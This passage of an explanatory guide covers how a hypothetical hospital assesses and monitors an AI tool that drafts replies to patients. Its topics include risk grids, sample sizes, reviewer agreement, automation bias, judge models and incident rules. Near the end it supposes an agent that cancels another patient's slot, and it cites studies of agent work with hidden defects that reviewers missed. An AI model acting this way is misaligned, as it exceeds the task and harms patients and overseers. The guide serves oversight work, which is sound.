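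Many NHS organisations don't do these assessments, or at least can't show that they did. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them, and 147 gave figures complete enough to use. In the median organisation, only 25.6% of digital tools had both safety reports. Across all the tools with data, 70.1% had neither. Organisations evidently counted tools differently, since one trust reported three and another 1,115, and a tool without a report isn't necessarily dangerous. The NHS has no central check on compliance, and a hospital that adopted the same rules without such a check could expect a similar result.

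### The hospital's hazard log

After the first round of work, part of the log might look like this.

| Hazard | Worst plausible harm | Safeguard | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft repeats a dose that a doctor has since changed | Death | Give the model the current medication list; exclude medication questions until tests are good enough | Machine-learning engineer | Controlled while the exclusion lasts |
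| Draft omits advice on when to seek urgent help | Death | Software adds advice that clinicians wrote in advance | Service manager | Needs a test |
| Sorting step files chest pain under paperwork | Death | Software searches every message for urgent symptoms first, and a nurse reads the matches | Service manager | Needs a test |
| New result arrives after the model writes the draft | Delayed treatment | Software discards the draft when the record changes | IT manager | Waiting for the supplier |
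| Draft reveals a diagnosis to a relative who shares the account | Loss of privacy, or violence at home | Model leaves out diagnoses the patient didn't mention | Privacy officer | Reduced, not removed |
| Patients who write in Spanish wait longer | Delayed treatment | Staff answer by urgency and arrival time in every language | Outpatient director | Open |

The last hazard involves no faulty draft at all. For the hazards that do, the team can make a rough calculation. Suppose 0.5% of the 10,000 monthly drafts contain a harmful error, meaning one that would injure the patient if the reply went out unchanged. This is lower than the share that testers would mark unsafe, because many unsafe drafts would do no injury. Suppose also that clinicians catch 60% of the harmful errors. The number that reach patients each month is

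$$10{,}000 \times 0.005 \times (1 - 0.60) = 20.$$

The result depends heavily on the catch rate, which the next section explains how to measure.

| Harmful errors that clinicians catch | Harmful replies reaching patients each month |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 60% | 20 |
| 40% | 30 |
| 20% | 40 |

If the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the harm doubles. A better model may not reduce harm if clinicians come to trust it and catch fewer of its errors. If the error rate halves to 0.25% but the catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, the hospital still sends out $25 \times 0.8 = 20$ harmful replies a month.

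A single catch rate also hides differences between hazards. Suppose 20 of the 50 harmful drafts give an outdated dose, and clinicians catch 90% of those, leaving 2. The other 30 omit a warning, and clinicians catch only 40%, leaving 18. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but 18 of the 20 missed drafts are omissions. Omissions could plausibly be harder to catch in practice. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, points out that a reader can correct a mistake on the page but has to realise for herself that something is missing.

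With these figures, excluding medication questions removes the 2 outdated doses and leaves the 18 omissions. If the prewritten advice prevents two thirds of the omissions, 10 remain, and clinicians miss 6 of them. If the tool also starts in only two clinics that handle a fifth of the messages, the expected number falls to 1.2 a month, or about 14 a year. These inputs are untested guesses, so the residual-risk statement should give a range.

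The team should then compare that number with the number of harmful replies clinicians would send without the tool, since they also make mistakes when they write their own. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates that a clinical note written by a person contains at least one error and four omissions on average. If clinicians without the tool would send 15 harmful replies a month, a tool that leads to 20 adds 5, and one that leads to 6 makes patients safer.

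### Safeguards that backfire

The most reliable safeguard removes the hazard. For example, the hospital can exclude medication questions. The next best safeguard works without anyone's attention, such as software that discards an outdated draft. Asking clinicians to be more careful is the least reliable, because those who missed an error when they were tired can miss it again for the same reason.

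Technical safeguards need testing because even one that seems sensible can increase serious errors. Asgari and colleagues, who work for a company that develops note-writing software, ran 18 experiments in which a model summarised the same 25 recorded consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. More precise instructions on style and structure cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. In another experiment, the model first broke the conversation into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47.

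Their headline rate also shows why error rates in a log need units. A supplier that quotes errors per sentence will seem far safer than one that quotes them per document. Across all the experiments, 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination, and 44% of those were major. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so roughly 42 sentences per 100 notes contained hallucinations, 19 of them major. Newer models probably do better, but the same conversion would apply.

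### Risk grids and priority numbers

The team won't have figures like these for every hazard. Many organisations therefore rate hazards on a grid, with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives three to eight bands per axis as typical. The Business Services Organisation (2026), which supports Northern Ireland's health service, scores each axis from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A result of 1 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high, and 15 or more extreme.

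Grids are quick to use and help a nurse and an engineer discuss the same hazard. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges that they are simple and that people value them most when data is scarce, but treats their flaws as serious. One flaw is that the scores are ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by a likelihood gives a number with no clear meaning. On the Northern Irish grid, a rare catastrophe scores $5 \times 1 = 5$ and an almost certain but negligible event scores $1 \times 5 = 5$, so both count as moderate.

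Designers can choose the rating for each cell of a risk grid instead of multiplying severity by likelihood, but very different harms can still get the same rating. The hazard log of UK Core, a set of British specifications for exchanging health records, uses such a grid. A very unlikely event that kills several patients gets a 3 out of 5, and so does a minor inconvenience to one patient that is almost certain to happen.

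The best-known case against grids is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. He also argued that the categories are a poor guide to where to spend money, and that two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

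He shows that a grid can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern in a hospital. Suppose severity $s$ and frequency $f$ are each scored from 0 to 1, and the grid splits each scale at 0.5. A hazard in the lower half of both is rated "low", and a hazard in the upper half of just one is rated "medium". If every hazard satisfies $f = 0.75 - s$, its true risk, severity times frequency, is $s(0.75 - s)$. The hazards rated low then have severities between 0.25 and 0.5 and risks between 0.125 and 0.141, while all the hazards rated medium have risks below 0.125. A team that dealt with the medium hazards first would put less risky hazards ahead of riskier ones in every case.

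Raters at the hospital could easily disagree about the same harm. Suppose that two drafts a month with an outdated dose reach patients, and that such a dose could kill. One team member considers a single draft, judges the chance negligible, and gets a 2 on the UK Core grid, which is acceptable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. Another considers a whole year, judges it almost certain that a wrong dose will go out, and gets a 5, which is unacceptable. The hospital can prevent this by defining likelihood in numbers, such as events per year across all its clinics. The raters could still disagree about severity, since the same wrong dose might kill one patient and make another slightly sick.

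Engineers often add a third score, for detection, and multiply it by severity and occurrence to get the risk priority number. Each score usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the fault in time. A draft with a dose that could kill is severe (10), uncommon (2) and fairly easy to catch (3), so its number is $10 \times 2 \times 3 = 60$. A draft with the wrong clinic opening hours is a nuisance (3), happens more often (5) and is a little harder to catch (4), so its number is also $3 \times 5 \times 4 = 60$, although nobody at the hospital would think the two equally urgent.

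The detection score also lets an untested claim lower a harm's priority. If the outpatient director claims that clinicians will read more carefully, and the team lowers the fatal dose's detection score from 3 to 1, the priority number drops to 20. The dose is still as dangerous as before, and nobody has measured whether clinicians read more carefully.

Cox advised using grids with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. The hospital could use a grid for a first sort, replace scores with counts where it has counts, and consider severity first. Any hazard that could kill would then need at least one safeguard besides a clinician's reading, whatever its score.

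### Rare disasters and harm to one group

An average is the same whether 20 people are injured separately or in one event. The calculation above also assumes that errors occur at a steady rate, but a software fault can cause many at once, which the team couldn't predict from last year's error rate. Suppose an update to the records system starts giving the model the wrong patient's medication list. The hospital produces about 333 drafts a day, so if staff take three days to find the fault, it could affect 1,000 drafts.

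Testing a few hundred messages can't rule out a one-in-a-million error, so limiting the damage is often the only safeguard available. For hazards this rare, it is more useful to ask how many patients one fault could reach before somebody switches the tool off. The hospital can lower that number without knowing how likely the fault is. It can have software check that the record number on each input matches the patient's, introduce every update in one clinic first, and cap the number of drafts per day until the first results are in.

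An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 drafts go to patients with kidney disease, who often need different doses and warnings, and 20 of the 50 harmful errors are in those drafts. The error rate is 4% for these patients and about 0.3% for everyone else, but the hospital's overall rate is still 0.5%. If the team's limit applies only to the total, the tool passes, so the log needs a separate entry and limit for each group the team has reason to think will fare worse.

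Stanford's ethics reviews found several such hazards. One tool predicted which cancer patients would need emergency care, but its developers had trained it on people who had come to the emergency department, so it might direct help towards patients who already tend to seek care. Another tool was meant to find artery disease that doctors miss in patients who are not white or not male, but the people it would screen were mostly white.

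A language model's wording can do harm. Moëll and Sand Aronsson give a hypothetical case in which a model describes a patient from an ethnic minority as "uncooperative" and a similar patient from the majority as "expressing concerns". Both notes would pass a test for medical accuracy. Teenagers are another group at particular risk, because parents often use their accounts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study in which fewer than 1% of GPT-4's replies disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. When a parent or other proxy had written the message, GPT-4 recognised this only 76% of the time. A single disclosure may be enough to harm a teenager who has asked about contraception, so the hospital has good reason to begin with adults.

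There is no formula for deciding whether a benefit to many patients justifies a risk to a few. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes how the university's ethics reviewers interview people involved with each tool and look especially for points where developers, managers, clinicians and patients want different things. At the hospital, clinicians might gladly accept a few clumsy replies if it meant less work in the evening, but a patient with kidney disease might not.

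### Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse

The team should write down its limits before it sees the test results, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be one the tool already meets. In the decision record, the team then compares each result with its limit and lists the conditions, who must meet them and by when. It also names the person who accepted the residual risk and states what would lead it to reopen the case.

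One useful test is a silent trial, which Stanford includes in its plans. The model runs on real incoming data, but staff don't see its output. The hospital could have the model draft replies for a month, compare them with what clinicians sent, and look for harmful differences without sending any drafts to patients. A silent trial doesn't test whether clinicians will catch errors, so the hospital also has to run a small live trial afterward.

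When a team rejects a tool, it should explain what would change its answer. Stanford's assessors do this routinely. They advised against the cancer tool in its proposed form because it required full-time nurses to contact fairly few patients, but they noted that the result might differ if the tool covered more types of cancer.

Callahan and colleagues assessed six tools for usefulness, cost and ethics in the first stage, but completed the two later stages for only one. The hospital's leaders moved two of the six into implementation. The paper's explanations for holding tools back mostly concern cost and the number of patients who would benefit, and none of the six was rejected mainly for being dangerous. The procedure probably saved money, since the paper cites an estimate that integrating a single model into a hospital's work costs over $200,000. The paper has no data on patients' outcomes,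 so it is unknown whether the procedure prevented injuries. The procedure is also slow, because the team had only enough staff to finish one stage of one assessment a month.

Stanford only partly assessed the GPT-4 drafting tool so that a pilot could begin. The assessors examined its ethical issues but skipped the estimates of usefulness and cost, which they thought unnecessary. That was understandable for a cheap trial, but time savings in live pilots have been inconsistent, so the imaginary hospital should make those estimates anyway. If the tool saves clinicians almost no time, even 14 harmful replies a year would be too many.

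## How does the team check the model's outputs?

The estimate of 20 harmful replies a month relied on guesses that 0.5% of drafts contain a harmful error and that clinicians catch 60% of those errors. To replace these guesses with measurements, the team has to read a sample of drafts and test what share of harmful errors clinicians catch. Both measurements go out of date because suppliers change models and clinicians change their habits.

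### How many drafts to read

Suppose the team reads $n$ randomly chosen drafts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the team can rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If a team reads 2,995 drafts, or about 3,000, and finds no failures, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 fails. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean drafts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the method to papers from 1934 and 1983. A team that accepts less confidence can read fewer drafts. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses 90%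 confidence, where the limit is $2.303/n$ and about 2,300 drafts would be enough.

The hospital's team reads a sample of 200 drafts each month. If none is harmful, the team can conclude only that the rate of harmful drafts is below about 1.5%, which could still mean 150 among the month's 10,000. If 0.5% of drafts were harmful, 37% of samples of this size would contain none.

The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 60%, the rate of noticed failures is $0.6p$, and the team needs

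$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-0.6 \times 0.001)} \approx 5{,}000.$$

At three minutes a draft, that is 250 hours for one reader. The whole team has about 55 hours a month.

The result also depends on three other assumptions that can fail: the drafts are a random sample of what the tool will handle, failures are independent, and the system stays the same while the team collects the sample. Failures often aren't independent, because one broken template can spoil a hundred drafts at once. At 200 drafts a month, the hospital would need 15 months to reach 3,000, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. It makes more sense to read a large sample once, before launch, and use the monthly 200 to look for big changes.

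If the team finds one failure in 3,000 drafts, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact version of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to language models. It points out that for rare failures the lower limit is often zero unless the sample is very large, so a clean test can't show that a tool never fails.

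A model that does well in testing can still produce many failures at full scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) observes that a model in use often answers orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried, so failures too rare to appear in a test can appear in use. The hospital produces 120,000 drafts a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 120 failures a year.

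### Rare dangers need their own samples

Suppose 1 message in 500 mentions chest pain. A random sample of 3,000 would include about six of them, and if all six drafts were clean, the team could rule out only failure rates above 39% for such messages. The overall result would look reassuring, but the team would know almost nothing about how the model performs for the patients most likely to die from a bad reply.

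The team can fix this by searching the archive for such messages. If it checks 300 messages about chest pain and all the drafts are sound, the limit on the error rate for that group falls to about 1%. The hazard log shows which groups need a targeted search. The team has to report these results separately or weight each group by its share of real messages, because adding 300 chest-pain messages to the general sample would distort the overall error rate.

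Developers have more refined methods. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call direct sampling highly inefficient for rare, severe failures. They instead check partly written answers and devote more attempts to the ones that seem to be heading towards a failure. This relies on signals from inside the model, which a hospital that rents its model usually can't see.

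### A rating guide and two blind readers

These calculations only work if reviewers agree on what counts as a failure. A rating guide defines failure, with examples of drafts that pass and drafts that fail, and includes a rule for doubtful cases. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a guide used in a two-month pilot in 2024. Software drafted 7,545 visit notes for 31 physicians, and physicians rated 356 of the notes. The guide had four kinds of error (accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias) and a scale from 0 to 5 for the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it.

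The hospital's guide could reuse the risk assessment's definition of a harmful error. Because omissions are easy to overlook, it should also include a question about whether anything is missing, such as advice on when to seek urgent help.

In blind double review, two people rate each draft without seeing each other's ratings. They also shouldn't know which version of the model wrote the draft, because a reviewer who expects the new version to be better may rate its drafts more generously.

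| | Second reviewer: harmful | Second reviewer: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: harmful | 12 | 9 |
| First reviewer: safe | 9 | 170 |

They agree on 182 of the 200, or 91%. That sounds excellent, but most of the drafts are safe, so two people who handed out labels at random would agree most of the time too. Each reviewer calls 21 drafts harmful, which is 10.5%. If both assigned that share of labels at random, they would agree on

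$$p_e = 0.105^2 + 0.895^2 \approx 0.812$$

of the drafts. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually used:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.91 - 0.812}{1 - 0.812} \approx 0.52.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On one widely used scale, 0.52 is "moderate". For comparison, three experts in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) used a common guide to rate 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science, without knowing which set-up had produced each one. The average kappa between pairs was 0.67.

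Kappa depends on how common the failures are, so the hospital shouldn't compare kappa values from samples with very different failure rates. If half the drafts had been harmful, the same 91% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.82.

The team can use the 18 drafts on which the reviewers disagreed to improve the guide. A third person can settle each one, and the team can then rewrite the part of the guide that caused the disagreement and test it on new drafts. If most of the disagreements concern missing warnings, for example, the guide probably doesn't specify which warnings a reply needs.

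The same table gives a rough estimate of how many harmful drafts both reviewers missed. Of the 21 drafts that the second reviewer called harmful, the first had also flagged 12, or 57%. If the first reviewer finds 57% of all harmful drafts and she flagged 21, there were about 37 in total. Together the two reviewers flagged 30 different drafts, so they missed about 7. This assumes that every flagged draft really was harmful and that the reviewers miss things independently. The second assumption is doubtful. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier work on visual search in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. If that also holds for drafts, the number missed is higher than 7.

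### How often do people miss a model's errors?

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors answer patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. At that catch rate, about 33 harmful replies a month would reach the hospital's patients instead of 20. The study was small, and doctors may read less carefully when they know the patients aren't real.

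Evidence from real inboxes is a little more encouraging. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in drafts. The drafts that clinicians chose to use had 60% fewer errors (0.27 per draft instead of 0.69), so clinicians were evidently rejecting many of the bad ones. But a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used were subtle failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling a patient to come in or leaving out advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. These errors should worry the hospital most, since missing warnings made up 18 of its 20 expected harmful replies.

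Human review can work well when errors are easy to see. *For the record* cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Readers notice a garbled word but may miss a wrong suggestion that is fluently written. How much such a suggestion misleads them seems to depend on when they see it and how much they already trust the source.

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strong automation bias can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.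 A system that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases is much worse than most hospitals would tolerate, so these figures don't carry over to the drafting tool, but they suggest that putting senior clinicians in charge of the inbox would reduce automation bias without removing it.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by a model's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors did significantly worse than those whose suggestions were error-free. The trial doesn't show how either group would have done without AI, which a hospital would want to know before buying a tool.

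Studies outside diagnosis found similar results. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists used a model's drafts to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The drafts were generally accurate, but the doctors still showed some automation bias. Telling the model what to change, instead of editing the text themselves, saved them effort but introduced new errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those that were off by two.

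These experiments differ too much to average into a single catch rate. The 60% guess for the hospital now looks optimistic for omissions, though it may be fair for a plainly visible wrong dose. Green wanted institutions to produce this evidence before relying on human oversight, and the hospital can only get it by testing its own clinicians on its own drafts.

### What helps reviewers catch more

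One remedy is to warn the reader about specific cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic light based on how accurate three other models judged the advice to be. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is real but could be small, and because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped.

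Another remedy is to plant errors. People are bad at finding things that seldom appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. The hospital's harmful drafts are rarer, at 1 in 200. Airports deal with this by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener about each one immediately afterwards.

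In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always had a T, with feedback after each, the students found more of the ordinary Ts with hardly any more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the students improved mostly at finding whichever kind the extra displays contained. If reading works like visual search, planting wrong doses would teach the hospital's clinicians to spot wrong doses but do little to help them notice missing warnings.

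Chen and Howe got a less favourable result. They compared having two people read every image with having one person read each image among many planted targets, which took the same total reading time. With planted targets, readers found more simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms, and they were about as good as before at telling tumours from healthy tissue. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. A false alarm in breast screening can frighten a woman and lead to further tests, but at the hospital it means a clinician rereads a sound draft, so the method may still be useful there even if it only makes readers more suspicious.

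The hospital could plant 100 flawed drafts a month among the 10,000. The software would have to stop each planted draft from reaching the patient, show the clinician what was wrong and then give her the real draft. If clinicians caught 60 of the 100, their overall catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. With 200 clinicians, each would see a planted draft about once every two months, which is too seldom to judge any one of them and may be too seldom to keep them alert. A clinic with a poor result could get more planted drafts for a few weeks.

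*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) offers a design for a proper test before launch. It gave 167 outside security analysts a queue of 25 suspicious emails each, including one malicious email that the AI agent had wrongly cleared and one harmless email it had wrongly flagged. Part of the analysts' pay depended on accuracy and speed, so they felt some of the pressure of a working day. The hospital could create similar pressure by testing its clinicians at the end of a shift, with other messages waiting.

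### A second model as judge

The team uses a second language model, usually called a judge, to check the drafts, because people can't read 10,000 a month twice. For each draft, the team gives the judge the rating guide, the patient's message, the relevant part of the record and the draft itself, and prompts it to classify whether the draft is harmful. Reviewers then read the drafts it flags.

The team also needs to test the judge. Suppose the team has 200 drafts that people have agreed are harmful, and the judge flags 160 of them. Its catch rate is 80%, give or take six percentage points. Suppose it also flags 5% of safe drafts. The month's 10,000 drafts include 50 harmful ones, so the judge would flag 40 harmful drafts and about 498 safe ones. Reading all 538 would take 27 hours, and only 7% would be harmful.

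The team therefore can't treat the share of flagged drafts, 5.4%, as the error rate. If the judge's catch rate is $s$, its false alarm rate is $f$ and it flags a share $q$ of all drafts, the estimated true rate is

$$\frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.05375-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.5\%.$$

The correction is sensitive to error in the false alarm rate. If the true rate were 4.9%, the estimate would rise to 0.63%. The correction works better for failures that are common or that the judge rarely confuses with sound drafts.

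The team should also find out what the judge misses, and the only practical way is to test it on drafts with known errors, including omissions. Reading a few unflagged drafts wouldn't be enough, because only ten of about 9,460 would be harmful and a sample of 200 would usually contain none of them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many more the team would get by pooling several judges.

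The hospital should have its judge compare each dose and date in a draft with the record, one at a time, instead of asking it for a general opinion. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked drafts, some with one wrong figure, by looking up lines in the source. It caught a third of the wrong figures with a single lookup and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line.

### What MedJUDGE found

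*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers validate language models used as judges in healthcare. The review screened 11,727 papers and included 49. In 13 of them, no human expert checked the judge. The other 36 used a median of three experts. Separately, 36 of the 49 studies reported no test for bias, such as whether the judge favors longer answers or the answer presented first. One study examined fairness between demographic groups. None tested whether the judge's verdicts stayed stable over time or examined whether it took account of the individual patient's history. Without that history, a judge can't identify that a standard dose is wrong for someone with kidney disease.

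Software judges agreed well with people on structured tasks, such as checking whether a document is complete, with agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93. On complex reasoning, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.71. Doctors often agreed with each other no better than that, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the judge is bad. The hospital should first measure how well its own reviewers agree. Li and colleagues suggest adding experts until one more expert changes the agreement score by less than 0.05.

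Their main worry is what they call shared ignorance. In 36 of the 49 studies the judge came from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 of those studies used no other kind. If a GPT model also wrote the text, the two models were probably trained on much the same material and have the same gaps, so the judge will miss errors that come from those gaps. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help much. If each of three judges is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the vote is wrong 11% of the time, at three times the cost of a single judge. The 0.6 is a stand-in from a study of how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer, so the 11% is only an illustration. Using a judge from a different developer than the model it checks is still worthwhile, because it adds little cost.

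The framework's tests are simple to run. The team can swap the order of the material, change the rating scale, and check whether longer drafts get better scores. Li and colleagues propose limits, such as less than 5% variation when the order changes, but say these are starting points that nobody has validated for clinical work. Order had a large effect in *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), where four models small enough to run on a laptop checked 49 examples against regulatory criteria. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, and changing the order of the questions lowered it by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models would probably do better.

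Li and colleagues also want organisations to test what they call hidden judges, meaning any step that scores, filters or sorts clinical text. The hospital already has one in the software that sorts every patient's messages into paperwork and medical questions. None of the 49 studies had examined a component like it.

How much a judge adds to clinician review depends on how often both miss the same drafts. Of 50 harmful drafts, clinicians who catch 60% miss 20, and a judge that catches 80% misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, 4 drafts get past both. If the judge misses only drafts that clinicians also miss, 10 do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that sites must measure this overlap by testing both on the same cases, because a doctor and a model can share a type of error without making it on the same patients, and a model that learned from doctors' writing may have picked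 up their habits. The hospital can run its judge on the planted drafts and count how many get past both the judge and the clinicians.

### After launch: reports and retesting

Once the tool is live, clinicians and patients will find failures that no tester thought of. A button beside each draft should let clinicians report a failure in a few seconds, and each reply should tell patients how to complain. These reports give the team examples of failures but don't show how common they are. If 50 drafts a month are harmful, and clinicians catch 30 of them and report one in five of those, the team gets 6 reports. If the number falls to 3 the next month, the drafts may have improved or the clinicians may be making less effort. The team uses the random sample and the planted errors to find out which.

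Supplier updates are the most obvious reason to test again, though other changes can do as much damage.

| What changed | What the hospital tests again |
|---|---|
| The supplier's model or its version | The full validation set, including the separate samples for rare dangers |
| The hospital's instructions or a safety filter | A fixed set of test messages, plus every hazard the change could affect |
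| The layout of clinic notes or another source | What text reaches the model, then drafts that depend on it |
| The clinics, languages or patients it serves | A new sample from that group |
| The judge model | Its agreement with people's ratings |

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that users can't always know when a supplier changes a model's weights. So the hospital should run the fixed set of test messages every week, whether or not the supplier has announced an update. Li and colleagues recommend this for judges too, with an alert when results move more than 5% from the baseline.

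The test set has to be large enough that random variation between runs rarely triggers such an alert. Suppose the model normally passes 95% of the test messages, and the alert goes off when the pass rate drops by five points. With 40 messages, that is two more failures than usual, which would happen by chance in about one run in seven. With 200 messages, a false alert would happen in fewer than one run in a hundred.

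### Incidents and when to switch off

Sorting incidents into levels saves argument at the moment when somebody has to act. The hospital might use four.

| Level | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clinician fixes a wrong opening time | The service manager logs it for the monthly review |
| 2 | A clinician catches a draft that would have injured someone | The team looks for similar drafts within two working days |
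| 3 | A harmful reply reaches a patient, with no known injury | A clinician contacts the patient the same day, and the team searches all drafts sent since the last change |
| 4 | A patient comes to harm, private information reaches the wrong person, or one fault could affect many patients | Whoever is on call suspends the tool, then tells the team |

If clinicians catch 60% of harmful errors, then for every two they catch at Level 2, they probably miss at least one more. Organisations are most tempted to ignore this level because the safeguard worked.

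The hospital also needs a rule for catching problems that build up slowly. The team expected 1.2 harmful replies a month in the two pilot clinics. If every harmful reply were detected, four or more in a month would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so four is a reasonable point at which to suspend the tool and look for a cause. The threshold should be much lower for a hazard the team believes it has removed, such as a wrong dose while medication questions are excluded, and the earlier rule of two in a week is already lenient for such a hazard.

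The people with authority to suspend the tool may hesitate if the clinics can no longer cope without it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff can lose skills they stop using, which makes it hard to take a model offline, and they recommend regular practice without AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise suggests reserving a share of decisions for people. The hospital could have clinicians answer a random 5% of messages without the model's draft. This would keep them in practice and let the team measure how often clinicians write harmful replies on their own, which it has so far had to guess.

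### Checking what an agent did

If the hospital lets the model confirm appointments by itself, the team will need to check more than its messages. A confirmation can be polite, clear and correctly dated even if the model booked the wrong clinic or cancelled somebody else's slot to make room. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

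Errors also accumulate over a series of steps. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step of a ten-step task right, it completes only about 90% of such tasks without a mistake.

The team should therefore keep a log of every record the agent opened, every change it made and the permission it used. Software can then check whether the changes to the booking system during each task match what the patient asked for. This catches a cancelled slot that no message mentions. The reviewer still has to understand the log, which is difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that people missed small but important errors in a long list of an agent's steps. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

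*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same gap between confidence and success. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a hidden way. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often still highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A reviewer at the hospital would do better with a specific question, such as whether any other patient's appointment changed, than with an instruction to look over the log.

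*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends using automatic rules for low-risk actions that are easy to undo, and human review for actions that are novel, irreversible or likely to do serious damage. It also recommends capping each reviewer's workload and pausing less important agents when the queue grows too long. Reviewers should be able to roll back actions as well as approve them. At the hospital, the agent could book a free slot on its own but would need a person's approval to cancel an appointment. The software would hold each cancellation for an hour before it took effect.

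### Monitoring abilities across many tools

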